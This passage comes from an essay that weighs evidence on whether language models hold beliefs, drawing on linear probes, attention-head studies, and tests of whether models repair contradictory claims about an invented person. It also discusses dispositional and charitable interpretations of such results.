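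The comparison calls for caution. The probe result for emergent misalignment comes from claims that deny or praise historical atrocities, while the other two rows concern outdated beliefs. The researchers also wrote the claims that the models had to defend, so a model that retracts a claim may never have been committed to it. The probes may respond to how plausible a claim sounds as well as to whether the model treats it as true. After training on in-character examples, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, nearly halfway to true, but the training had raised that average by only 0.05.

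The measures are more convincing together than individually. Within a role, models were more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores. The defence rate rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for claims one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, so a probe score is a poor predictor of whether a model will defend a particular claim.

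### Looking for beliefs in attention heads

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against the four standards for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. Mendozza and Søgaard trained probes on the main stream of activations that runs through a model's layers and on single attention heads, which are small components that move information between parts of a text.

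Large models did well on accuracy, since their activations strongly distinguished true statements from false ones. They also met the standard of use, because altering the activations along the direction found by a probe reliably changed the models' behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found a direction that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, models can have beliefs. These accounts include a minimal form of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do.

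The result on use makes it harder to argue that the probes find a pattern that the models ignore. But moderate coherence, like contradictory answers, could mean that the model's beliefs conflict, that they belong to separate parts, or that the probe is misreading some of them. Researchers could investigate by taking the same readings before and after presenting the claims about Ana together. If the score for "Ana is over 40" rose, the score for "Ana is 35" fell, and both changes carried over to questions about her year of birth, this would be good evidence of a repair. If both scores stayed high after the model had identified the conflict, that would support the view that its beliefs are incoherent.

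*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* presents the underlying problem as choosing which features an internal representation must have to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards are one list of such features. Someone who required more coherence could accept all of these measurements and still deny that the models have beliefs.

### Reading awareness off the answers

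A critic could object that a tester can explain any result by saying the model was unaware of the conflict. If the model gives up a claim after seeing the conflicting claims together, the tester concludes that it had been unaware of the conflict, and if it doesn't, the tester can say that it is still unaware. Unrestricted awareness sets have the same problem, because they can fit any list of answers.

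The objection holds if a tester decides what the model was aware of after seeing whether it corrected itself. The tester can avoid this by choosing a separate measure of awareness in advance, such as whether the model can tell the conflicting claims from similar but consistent ones. The diagnosis then makes a testable prediction that the model will correct itself much more often on conflicts it can identify than on those it can't. If the rates were the same, awareness would not explain the corrections.

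Internal activations might eventually provide another measure. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) examines what changes inside one openly available model when it reads something that can't be true, before it judges or explains the text. As the title indicates, the model represents impossibility differently from ordinary falsehood. Such a signal could show that a model had registered a conflict it didn't mention. But a model doesn't always use the information a probe can find in it, so the signal would also have to predict the model's corrections.

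### If belief is only a disposition

On a dispositional view, believing that Ana is over 40 means being inclined to say so, to invite her to the right dinner, and so on. After describing how a model would respond in every circumstance, there may be no further fact about whether its beliefs are divided or incoherent. An access table, which lists the information available under each condition, could then describe the model's beliefs completely.

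Most of the scheme survives this objection because its predictions are about dispositions. Two models might give the same contradictory answers in separate sessions but respond differently when those answers appear together. One always gives up a claim, while the other identifies the conflict and keeps them all. The two diagnoses still describe this real difference in dispositions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the similarly modest view that a model that meets suitable functional conditions has a real mental state, even if that state is much simpler than a human belief.

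The objection is stronger when a model's dispositions conflict. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ask whether the reasons a model gives for choosing between two options match the pattern in its choices. If a model always says that Ana is 35 but always treats her as over 40 when it plans a dinner, someone who holds a dispositional view has to weigh what the model says against what it does, and may have no principled way to do so. A tester should then report both patterns without insisting that one of them is the model's belief.

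### Charity as a reason for the kinder diagnosis

People usually interpret each other charitably, assuming that a speaker makes sense unless they have good reason to think otherwise. The interpretationist view makes this assumption part of attributing beliefs. Saying that a model overlooked a conflict is more charitable than saying it knowingly accepted one, so a charitable tester might favour bounded awareness before doing any experiments.

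Charity may be a sensible way to choose a first hypothesis, but it isn't evidence for that hypothesis. Bounded awareness predicts that a model will correct itself when the conflict becomes apparent, and a model can fail to do so. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, describes a search for the right high-level terms for how language models make decisions and draw inferences. By that standard, a diagnosis should describe the model's behaviour better than the alternatives do, even if one of them is more charitable. It also isn't obviously uncharitable to say that a model has no settled belief when it is making up a story.

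A charitable tester would count all 15 unrepaired contradictions in the invented test as oversights. In nine of them, the model stated that the claims could all be true, which supports this reading. In the other six, it stated that they couldn't, so the tester would have to assume that it didn't understand its own statement. That assumption is reasonable if the model often calls consistent claims inconsistent. If it rarely does, and it still affirms all three claims when the tester repeats the question, the evidence favours incoherent belief.
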